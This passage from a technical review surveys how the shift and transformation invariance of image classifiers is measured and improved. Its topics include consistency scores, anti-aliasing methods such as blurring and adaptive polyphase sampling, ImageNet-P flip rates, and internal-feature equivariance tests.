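With 1,000 photographs, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for a rate of 6% and 2.5 points for a rate of 20%. The differences in label-change rates among the three PyTorch networks are therefore too small to distinguish them. The two versions of ResNet50 clearly differ despite the shared architecture name, so a consistency score applies to one trained network rather than to every network with that architecture.

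An average change of 0.086 in the probability is large for a one-pixel shift. But the average covers all photographs, including those that kept their label, so it doesn't show how far the probability moved when the label changed.

A one-pixel change altered the label more often when the embedded photograph was smaller. When the photograph was close to 220 pixels, about the size that VGG16 and ResNet50 expect, the label changed about 10% of the time. Near 100 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30%. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, and almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers appear in centred close-ups of the face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly without learning to handle a dog that appears small and in a corner.

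To test this explanation more directly, they scored how typical each of 1,000 photographs was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using features from ResNet50's second-to-last layer. Under the crop protocol, the rate of label changes was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. The test might be partly circular, because a photograph with unstable features might also score as less typical. But all three networks showed nearly the same pattern, even though the features came from only one of them.

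A network's consistency under the same one-pixel shift can be near 100% or near 70%, depending on which photographs the tester chooses. Its ImageNet score may therefore be a poor guide to its consistency on security camera footage, where people appear far away and off-centre.

Training on more varied pictures makes a classifier more consistent, within limits. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 pictures they had shrunk and moved around on a black background, and another on pictures they had enlarged and cropped. Each network became more consistent mainly on pictures made the same way as its training pictures.

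### How subsampling breaks shift invariance

Zhang demonstrates the cause with a row of eight values: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 divides the row into pairs and keeps the larger value from each, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. A cyclic shift by one pixel turns the row into 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Every pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum of the outputs doubles from 2 to 4, so even a classifier that uses only this sum receives a different input.

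Max-pooling combines two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which is shift-equivariant and turns the original row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second, subsampling, keeps every other value, so the result is either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the shift. This is an example of aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal and the samples form a misleading pattern. To avoid aliasing, the grid needs at least two samples per cycle of the fastest variation in the signal.

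A shift by two pixels, the length of the stride, does not cause this problem. In a deep network, however, the strides of successive layers multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so they expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* found that accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling stride and dipped in between. Testing only even shifts, or only multiples of 32, may therefore overstate a classifier's invariance.

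Two further experiments by Azulay and Weiss support this account. In the first, they trained new output layers on the features from different depths of each network. With features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. In the second, they trained a small network without any subsampling on CIFAR-10. Its predictions were perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version with subsampling, but this design takes far too much computation for large photographs.

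### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang inserts the blur between the two steps of max-pooling. In the example, he replaces each value with a weighted average, giving the value itself a weight of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours a weight of 1/4. The two possible outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but by much less, and both now add up to 3.

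He tested filters of several widths. The table shows results for the widest, which average seven values on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Accuracy is measured on unshifted images.

| Network and data | Consistency | With blur | Accuracy | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10, trained without shifts | 88.1% | 98.1% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, trained with shifts | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
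| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.1% | 88.3% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 89.8% | 91.7% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, a network with the blur that was trained without shifted images was more consistent than an ordinary network trained with them. The gains on ImageNet are smaller, but the blur raised ResNet50's consistency by 2.1 points, while switching from ResNet50 to ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, raised it by only 0.6.

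Higher accuracy explains little of the improvement in consistency. In ResNet50, the blur reduced disagreements between copies by about 20% but errors by only about 4%. In the VGG trained with shifts, consistency rose while accuracy fell slightly.

Zhang also let the network adjust the blur filters during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the five-weight version's consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct labels but does not directly reward agreement between shifted copies.

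The blur also helped with movements other than shifts. On ImageNet-P, a collection of short sequences in which a picture changes gradually, ResNet50's raw rate of label changes between neighbouring frames fell from 7.92% to 6.90%. For shifts it fell from 4.86% to 3.78%, for rotations from 6.79% to 5.67%, and for changes of size from 11.32% to 9.45%. The rate rose only for sequences with changing brightness, from 3.03% to 3.15%.

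Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own protocols and found a smaller benefit. When the embedded photograph had an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. For the least typical photographs, the rate under the crop protocol reached 20%.

They explain the shortfall with another small example. A single bright pixel, after blurring and subsampling, becomes 0, 4, 4, 0. If the pixel starts one place over, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so their sums don't reveal the shift. But neural networks apply a nonlinear function after most layers, often one that sets low values to zero. If everything below 5 becomes zero, the first row adds up to 0 and the second to 6. Blurring makes the two rows similar but not identical, and the nonlinear function can magnify the remaining difference.

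### Cyclic shifts and the edge of the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), avoids the problem by choosing the sampling grid according to the content. With a stride of 2, a row has two possible grids, the even and odd positions, and a two-dimensional image has four. APS computes the norm of the values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest norm. In Zhang's example, the candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift swaps the candidates but doesn't change their norms, so APS keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 either way. The two outputs differ only in position, so a nonlinear step has no other difference to magnify.

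On ImageNet, APS raised a ResNet18's consistency under cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Some versions that combined APS with blurring fell just short of 100% consistency. In the worst of these, 10 of 50,000 images had two grids with the same norm, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

The architecture of a network with APS guarantees 100% consistency on every picture, even before training, when the weights are random and the predictions worthless. When CIFAR-10 pictures were turned upside down, a ResNet18 with APS and blurring stayed at 100% consistency, although its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 47.6%. Learned invariance weakens on unfamiliar pictures. In a network that had learned its invariance from shifted training pictures, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% on the upside-down pictures.

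The guarantee also depends on the cyclic shift. Chaman and Dokmanić trained a second set of networks with ordinary padding, in which the layers treat everything outside the picture as zero. They tested these by adding a black border of 3 pixels to each picture and cropping it at random. The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| | Cyclic shifts | Random crops with a black border |
|---|---|---|
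| Ordinary subsampling | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blur, five weights | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| APS | 100% | 95.1% |
| APS and blur, five weights | 100% | 96.3% |

APS is almost two points more consistent than blurring under cyclic shifts, but the two tie when the edges change. Small differences at the border spread inwards from layer to layer, and a better choice of grid cannot remove them. Consistency also depends on image size. APS was 98.1% consistent under cyclic shifts on images 30 pixels wide, which shrink to an odd width inside the network, because a shift cannot map every second position exactly onto the remaining positions when a ring has an odd number of them.

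Cyclic shifts isolate the effect of subsampling because no information enters or leaves the image. Shifman and Weiss found that a guarantee for cyclic shifts does not extend to crop shifts. Real movement rarely produces cyclic shifts, but a 360-degree camera produces horizontal ones when it turns, and an object on a uniform background looks the same after a cyclic shift as after a real movement, as long as it stays in the frame.

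Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, deliberately used a uniform white background. They cut 200 objects out of photographs and moved each one across it, a pixel at a time, to every position, so the object stayed complete and nothing changed at the edge of the image. They compared internal features rather than labels, and found that Zhang's blur largely removed the fluctuations over a few pixels but did little for movements across the whole frame. High consistency for small shifts therefore doesn't imply high consistency for large ones. A drawback of the white background is that few training photographs look like that.

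### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

A smoothly moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels, so *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also measured consistency under half-pixel shifts. APS doesn't guarantee consistency under these shifts, because they create new pixel values instead of only rearranging the old ones.

Michaeli and colleagues modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that no layer causes aliasing. Before each subsampling step, a filter removes all detail too fine for the coarser grid. The usual nonlinear functions can create arbitrarily fine detail that no finite grid can represent, so the researchers replaced them with quadratic polynomials. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can compute the square on a finer grid, remove the excess detail and return to the original grid. The researchers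 also changed the normalisation layers to rescale the whole layer by one number instead of rescaling each position separately.

They then compared the result with the original network and with a version that uses APS. They measured consistency under random cyclic shifts and worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every shift in a set. All figures are percentages for ImageNet.

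| | Ordinary ConvNeXt | With APS | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unshifted | 82.12 | 82.11 | 81.04 |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.82 | 99.998 | 100 |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.03 | 93.23 | 100 |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts up to 31 pixels | 76.63 | 82.11 | 81.04 |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps up to 31.5 pixels | 73.65 | 79.68 | 81.04 |
| Worst-case accuracy, finer fractions up to 1 pixel | 77.82 | 76.31 | 81.04 |

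For whole-pixel shifts, APS is the best choice because it gives almost perfect consistency without losing accuracy. With half-pixel shifts, its advantage over the ordinary network shrinks to 1.2 points of consistency. The alias-free network is perfectly consistent in both tests but loses 1.08 points of accuracy, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation. It also took 418 hours to train instead of 84 and takes more than six times as long to classify an image.

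The last two rows show that a grid with many shifts can test few distinct cases. The half-pixel grid contains 3,969 shifts, but a network with APS responds identically to any two that differ by whole pixels, so the grid tests such a network on only four distinct cases (a whole or a half step in each of the two directions). The finer grid covers a much smaller distance but uses fractions with denominators up to 12, which gives 46 different positions in each direction. APS does worse than the ordinary network on this finer grid.

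The alias-free network's perfect score depends on using cyclic shifts with sinc interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues also tested bilinear interpolation with a black border, and crop shifts. In both tests, the network's worst-case accuracy was no longer constant, but at the largest shift ranges it still beat the other two networks, by more than 4 points with bilinear interpolation and by 2 to 3 points with crop shifts.

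### Results from 2025 and 2026

Michaeli and Soudry applied the alias-free approach to the transformer XCiT in 2025. Half-pixel consistency rose from 82.0% to 98.7% in the smaller model and from 89.8% to 99.4% in the larger one. They kept the usual nonlinear function because polynomials reduced accuracy too much, so the scores stayed below 100%. Training the larger model took 487 hours, seven times as long as training the original.

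They also compared the worst-case accuracy of XCiT and other transformers. Of these others, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts. But under small fractional shifts with bilinear interpolation, it did better than Swin, CvT and the ordinary XCiT, whose designs borrow more from convolutional networks. The type of shift can therefore change which architecture looks more invariant.

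Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated digits. Their subsampling method describes each feature map with smooth curves centred on a reference point that moves with the content. The paper claims invariance to arbitrary shifts, but its proof covers only whole-pixel cyclic shifts, not crops or shifts by a fraction of a pixel. APS already had a guarantee for whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

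Consistency also applies to models that answer questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a text as input. They shifted each picture cyclically to the left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels and compared the answer with the one for the original. On NaturalBench, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the share of shifted copies that changed the answer was:

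| Model | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% |
| InternVL | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 8% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from only the first 560 images, so their rankings are uncertain. Stronger models have appeared since, and these results don't show whether those models are more consistent when an image is shifted.

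The similarity between these rates and those of ImageNet classifiers is misleading, because many of the questions have only two possible answers. Random guesses on two copies would agree about half the time on those questions, but only 0.1% of the time with 1,000 labels. The rates also depend on the type of question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of changed answers was 6% on NaturalBench and 12% on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images only by multiples of four pixels, so their test could miss changes that occur at odd or fractional shifts.

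## Flip rates along gradually transformed sequences

A flip test moves a picture gradually and counts how often the label changes along the way, whereas a consistency test compares only two versions of the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-P collection for flip tests. They argue that erratic predictions under small changes undermine users' trust. Zhang also tested his blur on ImageNet-P.

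ImageNet-P contains ten sequences for every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, one for each type of change. Four types are geometric: translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. The other six are two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow and brightness. Each sequence has more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, the photograph slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. Each step is small, so even the last frames look like ordinary photographs.

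Every network classifies the same frames, so the test needs no search or gradients. It still takes a lot of computation, because 50,000 photographs, ten types of perturbation and 31 frames per sequence make 15.5 million images for each network to classify. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept to ten types to limit this computation.

### Flip probability and flip rate

Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, all with the same type of change $p$, and let $c_i$ be the number of frames in sequence $i$ whose label differs from that of the frame before. The flip probability of a network $f$ is the total number of these flips divided by the number of neighbouring pairs:

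$$FP_p^f = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a network labels two six-frame sequences A A B A A A and A A A B B B. The first has two flips and the second has one. Together the sequences have ten pairs of neighbouring frames, so the flip probability is 30%.

The flip rate divides this by the flip probability of AlexNet on the same sequences:

$$FR_p^f = \frac{FP_p^f}{FP_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

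If AlexNet flips on 50% of the pairs in the example, the network's flip rate is 0.6, which papers print as 60. The mean flip rate is the unweighted average over the ten types. Lower rates are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Each frame in a noise sequence adds fresh noise to the original photograph, so the frames don't form a gradual movement. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean first frame rather than with its neighbour, as they do for the other sequences, so the mean flip rate averages two kinds of comparison.

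### Changes in the top five labels

A network can keep its top label while the labels below it change places. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the five most probable labels in neighbouring frames. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the new rank of the label that previously had rank $i$. Their distance between the two lists is equivalent to

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\, i - \min(\sigma(i),\, 6) \,\big|.$$

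The distance adds up how many places each of the original top five labels moves, counting every rank below fifth as sixth. If the first two labels swap places, the distance is 2. If the fifth and sixth swap, it is 1, because only one of them was in the top five. Reversing the top five gives 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4, or 12. If a label from outside the top five takes first place and pushes the others down by one, the distance is 5, but undoing that change gives 9, so playing a sequence backwards can change its score.

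The top-5 distance for one type of change is the average of $d$ over neighbouring frames, divided by AlexNet's average. On scale sequences AlexNet averages 4.48, so ResNet-50's normalised score of 67% corresponds to a raw distance of about 3.0. The mean top-5 distance is the average of the normalised scores over all ten types.

A change to a network can improve its score on one of the two measures and worsen it on the other. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales features inside the network, lowered VGG-19's mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised its mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that it made the network less robust to these perturbations. The top-5 distance supports that conclusion, but the mean flip rate improved slightly.

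### Raw rates behind the normalised scores

The published flip rates are percentages of AlexNet's rate for the same transformation. AlexNet's label changes between 11.01% of neighbouring frames for translation, 13.10% for rotation, 7.05% for tilt and 23.53% for scale. ResNet-50's flip rate of 44 for translation therefore means that its label changes on 0.44 × 11.01%, or about 4.8%, of steps. The last four columns of the table convert the published flip rates in this way.

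| Network | Error | Mean flip rate, all ten types | Mean flip rate, geometric types | Translate | Rotate | Tilt | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 11.0% | 13.1% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 74.9 | 61.0 | 5.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 72.8 | 67.0 | 6.9% | 8.6% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 66.9 | 51.0 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
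| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 65.1 | 52.0 | 5.0% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 58.0 | 50.3 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 11.3% |

Over the 30 steps of a 31-frame sequence, ResNet-50 changes its label about 1.5 times on average when the photograph slides and 3.4 times when it changes size. Normalisation hides this difference. Tilt gives ResNet-50 its worst flip rate of the geometric types, at 57, but the fewest raw flips.

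The mean flip rate over all ten types is a poor guide to geometric invariance. ResNet-50's mean is almost nine points lower than VGG-19's overall, but less than one point lower on the geometric types. Nearly all of the difference comes from noise, blur, snow and brightness, where ResNet-50 averages 63 and VGG-19 averages 77. ResNet-18 has a better overall score than VGG-11, but VGG-11 flips less on all four geometric types, despite its slightly higher error rate.

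Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) report a more extreme case in *NoisyMix*, using raw flip probabilities on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. They trained one ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another. The CutMix network had a mean flip probability of 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the ordinary one. Yet on the geometric types it averaged 2.0%, slightly below the ordinary network's 2.2%. White noise raised its overall mean, changing the CutMix network's label 72% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary network.

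### What neighbouring frames can't reveal

A network can make far fewer errors than another and still have a worse flip probability. Suppose the correct label for a 31-frame sequence is "otter", and one network switches to "beaver" at the second frame and never switches back. It is wrong on 30 frames, but it flips only once in 30 steps, so its flip probability is 3.3%. Another network predicts "beaver" for a single frame in the middle and then returns to "otter". It is wrong on one frame, but its flip probability is 6.7% because the return counts as a second flip.

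Comparing every frame with the first one, as ImageNet-P already does for noise, would give 100% for the first network and 3.3% for the second, and would need no new predictions. But a network that alternates between two labels at every frame would score about 50%, as would one that changes its label once, halfway through, and keeps the new one, even though the alternating network is far more erratic. The two comparisons measure different things, and a tester can report both from the same run.

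The flip probability also depends on the size of the steps. If a translation sequence covered the same distance in half-pixel steps, it would have twice as many pairs of neighbouring frames. A network that changes its label once would still flip once, so its flip probability would halve. ResNet-50's flip probabilities of 6.8% for rotation and 11.3% for scale also don't show that it handles rotation better than scaling, because steps of rotation and scaling have no common unit.

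Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing frames two steps apart for a harder test, and they provide code for it. Away from the ends of a sequence, a lasting change of label produces one flip between neighbouring frames but two disagreements between frames two steps apart. A single frame labelled differently from those around it produces two of each. If the count nearly doubles at the wider gap, most of the flips were probably lasting changes.

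A wider gap doesn't always make the test harder. Subsampling with a stride of 2 can make a network treat even and odd positions differently. If such a network predicts "otter" at even positions and "beaver" at odd ones, its prediction flips at every one-pixel step but never between positions two pixels apart.

### Steady predictions that are wrong

Like every invariance score, the flip probability ignores the correct label, so an inaccurate network can still score well.

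Choosing a network by flip rate alone can mean choosing one that makes many more mistakes, as studies of adversarial training show. This method trains a network on pictures whose pixels an algorithm has altered to cause as many errors as possible. In Erichson and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 33.3, compared with 58.0 for the ordinary network. However, its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 63.9% instead of 76.1%. It was also less accurate on ImageNet-C, a companion collection of photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and other damage (32.1% compared with 39.2%). In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also found that adversarial training improved ImageNet-P scores but reduced ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.3% to 57.8%.

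The obvious remedy is to publish accuracy on the same frames. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) did so in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, so readers can check whether a network became steadier by more than its accuracy alone would suggest.

### Familiar movements and the choice of AlexNet

Many networks are trained on randomly cropped photographs, and moving the crop window is a form of translation. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge this overlap but allow cropping because it is standard practice. They discourage training on the benchmark's own perturbations and ask researchers to state clearly whether they have done so. They also supply four other types of change, including shear, so that researchers can tune their methods without using the test sequences. These rules make scores easier to interpret, but a low translation score still partly reflects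 training on similar shifts.

The choice of AlexNet as the reference has a smaller effect. Dividing two networks' scores by AlexNet's can't change their order on a single type of sequence, but it can change the order of their averages because it affects how much weight each type gets. One of Erichson and colleagues' ResNet-50s used Manifold Mixup, which trains on blends of the internal features of two pictures. Its mean flip rate on the geometric types is 51.1, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 50.3. The two networks' average raw flip probabilities are effectively tied, at 6.73% and 6.75%.

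A raw average isn't neutral either, since scale accounts for about 42% of ResNet-50's raw total over the geometric types and tilt for only 15%. Publishing the columns separately avoids this problem and lets readers choose weights that suit their application.

### Geometric scores after 2019

Later researchers lowered flip rates by changing the training or the network. The table shows raw flip probabilities from two studies that published the columns for geometric transformations. The ResNet-50 results come from Erichson and colleagues and were converted from flip rates using AlexNet's values. The ResNet-101 results come from Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*.

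| Network and method | Accuracy | Translate | Rotate | Tilt | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 77.5% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 63.9% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-50, NoisyMix | 77.6% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
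| ResNet-101, ordinary | 77.4% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-101, Zhang's blur | 77.4% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-101, Hossain and colleagues' method | 81.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 7.0% |

Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two pictures and their labels, is another case where the mean flip rate can mislead on its own. It improved ResNet-50's mean from 58.0 to 56.4 but made the network less stable under translation, rotation and tilt.

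AugMix combines each training picture with several altered versions of itself and rewards the network for giving similar outputs for all of them. NoisyMix adds blending between pictures and random noise. Both methods probably owe much of their success to rewarding agreement directly, which ordinary training does not do. Both also train on shifted, rotated and sheared pictures, so the translation and rotation columns overstate their advantage. But NoisyMix also roughly halved flips under tilt and scale, which the paper doesn't list among the training operations. Training on the same transformations therefore can't be the whole explanation, although shear does resemble tilt.

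Hossain and colleagues instead changed the network to address the weakness that Azulay and Weiss had found in Zhang's blur. Their network learns its own blur filters and blurs more strongly in deeper layers, where they found more fine detail. The usual nonlinear function can restore detail that the blur removed, so they replaced it with one that leaves small positive values unchanged and gradually levels off for large ones. Translation flips fell by 46%, but tilt flips fell by only 19%. Accuracy also rose by four points, so some of the drop in flips may come from fewer errors.

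### Larger models and more data

Other networks reached much lower mean flip rates, but the studies that report them give only averages over all ten types. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) tested networks that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. One of them had the same architecture as a network trained only on ImageNet, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the training data. The additional pictures reduced the mean flip rate by 16%, from 46.1 to 38.8, and errors by 14%.

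Increasing the size of the Instagram-trained network then reduced the mean flip rate by a further 28%, to 27.8, while errors fell by 18%. Across the three largest networks, the top label kept getting steadier, as measured by the mean flip rate, but the stability of the top-5 list barely changed, with mean top-5 distances of 53.7, 53.9 and 52.9.

Xie and colleagues' Noisy Student method has the lowest mean flip rate in these studies, 12.2. A teacher network labels a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and a student network learns to reproduce those labels from altered versions of the photographs. The student then becomes the next teacher. The same student scored 12.2 on pictures 299 pixels wide and 14.2 on pictures 224 pixels wide. The 14.2 is directly comparable with Orhan's 27.8, which was also measured at 224 pixels.

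EfficientNet-L2, the same network trained without a teacher, is the baseline for judging the method itself. It scored 27.2 on the smaller pictures, so Noisy Student reduced flips by 48%. Errors on the ImageNet-P frames fell by only 24%, from 19.6% to 14.8%, so flips fell by more than the accuracy gain would suggest. Xie and colleagues note that their training alterations include shifts and rotations. The baseline also trained with these alterations, but only the student was trained to match a teacher's labels on millions of additional altered photographs.

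Without a separate column for each geometric transformation, readers can't tell from the results how invariant this network is to any particular one. A flip rate of 12.2 on translation would mean that the label changes on about 1.3% of steps, but the network's actual flip rate on translation could be higher or lower.

Tang and colleagues reported raw average flip rates, without dividing by AlexNet's. Under the same training settings, the steadiest of their 49 standard architectures was ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network. Training also had a large effect. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, flipped on 9.9% of comparisons with the shared settings and on 6.6% with settings designed for transformers. Adding a mild form of adversarial training reduced this to 3.8%, while accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%. A classifier can therefore be made steadier without the heavy loss of accuracy seen in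 the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 has a raw average of 7.9%, so the same transformer looks less steady than that network with the shared settings, but flips about half as often with adversarial training.

### Flip measures in 2025 and 2026

These ImageNet-P scores all date from 2019 to 2022. Some recent work uses "flip" for a different comparison. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models with cyclic shifts, padding and cropping, scaling, rotation and added text. Its instance flip rate is the share of altered copies whose answer differs from the answer for the original. A lasting change of answer therefore counts on every copy it affects, and a return to the original answer adds nothing. The measure does not show how often the answer would change during a continuous movement.

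Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests also use the original picture as the reference. Averaged over all types of visual change, 4% to 9% of altered copies received a different answer, depending on the model. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) samples five altered versions for each type of change and scores how far the model's internal features spread, instead of counting labels. Three studies are too few to establish that researchers have abandoned ImageNet-P, but none of their scores can be compared with a flip rate from 2019, because they are based on different pairs of pictures or different outputs.

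## Measuring changes in internal features

Flip rates and consistency scores don't measure changes in a network's internal features that leave the label unchanged. These changes can still matter because many systems use the features for tasks other than the original classification.

CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts a picture and each label the user supplies into vectors (lists of numbers), then predicts the label whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. Shifting the picture can move its vector a long way without changing the prediction if the labels are "otter" and "truck", but a small movement may change it if they are "otter" and "beaver". A consistency score for CLIP therefore applies to one list of labels, whereas a measurement of the picture's vector doesn't depend on the list.

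### Firing rates of single units

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested one unit at a time. They set a threshold for each unit so that it fires, meaning that its output exceeds the threshold, for about 1% of random inputs. Then they took inputs that activated the unit almost as strongly as possible, transformed them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The score of unit $i$ is

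$$S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)},$$

where $L(i)$ is the share of transformed inputs that make the unit fire and $G(i)$ is the share of random inputs that do. A unit that fires for everything has $L = G = 1$ and scores only 1. A unit that fires for 1% of random inputs and half of the transformed ones scores 50, and the maximum at that threshold is 100.

The inputs were either striped patterns, which the researchers shifted or rotated, or patches of video. The transformed copies of a video patch were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later, so the test could include an object rotating in depth. The table shows scores for a convolutional deep belief network, an early design with built-in pooling.

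| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted stripes | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Turned stripes | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, translation | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, rotation in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Units in the second layer cover 31 by 31 pixels, compared with 11 by 11 in the first, so the same movement is smaller relative to the area they cover. This probably explains part of the increase in invariance. In stacked autoencoders, which have no built-in pooling, invariance rose only modestly with depth, and the deeper networks had slightly less shift invariance but more rotation invariance.

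Testing channels separately misses cases where a transformation shifts the response from one channel to another. For example, when an image of a vertical edge is rotated by 90 degrees, a channel that responds to vertical edges stops responding and one that responds to horizontal edges starts. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) therefore measures both invariant channels and groups of channels that transform together.

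### Maps between original and transformed features

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a rule that predicts how a whole layer changes. Write $\phi(x)$ for the layer's features and $T$ for a transformation. They fitted a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$\phi(T(x)) \approx A\,\phi(x) + b,$$

with the same $A$ and $b$ for every photograph. If such a map exists, the transformation has rearranged the information in the features without destroying it.

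To test the maps, they transformed ImageNet photographs, inserted a map into AlexNet to undo the transformation's effect at one layer, and used the remaining layers to classify the result. AlexNet's error on unaltered photographs was 43%.

| Position of the map | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn | Shrinking to 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75% | 75% | 61% |
| After layer 1 | 43% | 44% | 45% |
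| After layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| After layer 5 | 51% | 53% | 50% |

After a quarter turn, the first layer's features evidently still contained nearly everything the classifier needed, but the later layers couldn't use them in rotated form. For scaling, the map reduced the error from 61% to 50% or less, which contradicts Lenc and Vedaldi's statement that it is no better than leaving the features alone.

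They also counted a channel as invariant if the map could leave it unchanged with little loss of classification performance. In layer 5, 99.6% of channels were invariant to left-right flips and 98.4% to shrinking, but only 18.4% to upside-down flips and 21.9% to quarter turns. Photographs often contain mirrored and smaller objects but rarely upside-down ones.

Any measure based on feature distance can understate how much an error affects classification, because even a small error can matter a lot if it lies in a direction that the later layers use. For upside-down flips, from layer 3 onwards, the fitted map that reproduced the features most closely gave worse classifications than a map fitted to the classification task.

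Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, applied linear maps to vision transformers. The maps stayed accurate for transformations whose order doesn't matter, such as shifts, but became less accurate for three-dimensional rotations as more rotations were applied in succession. They argue that, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, a network with a fixed number of layers can't represent all such rotations exactly. That argument is open to question because the network receives only the final picture, in which the rotations have already been combined.

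### The Lie derivative

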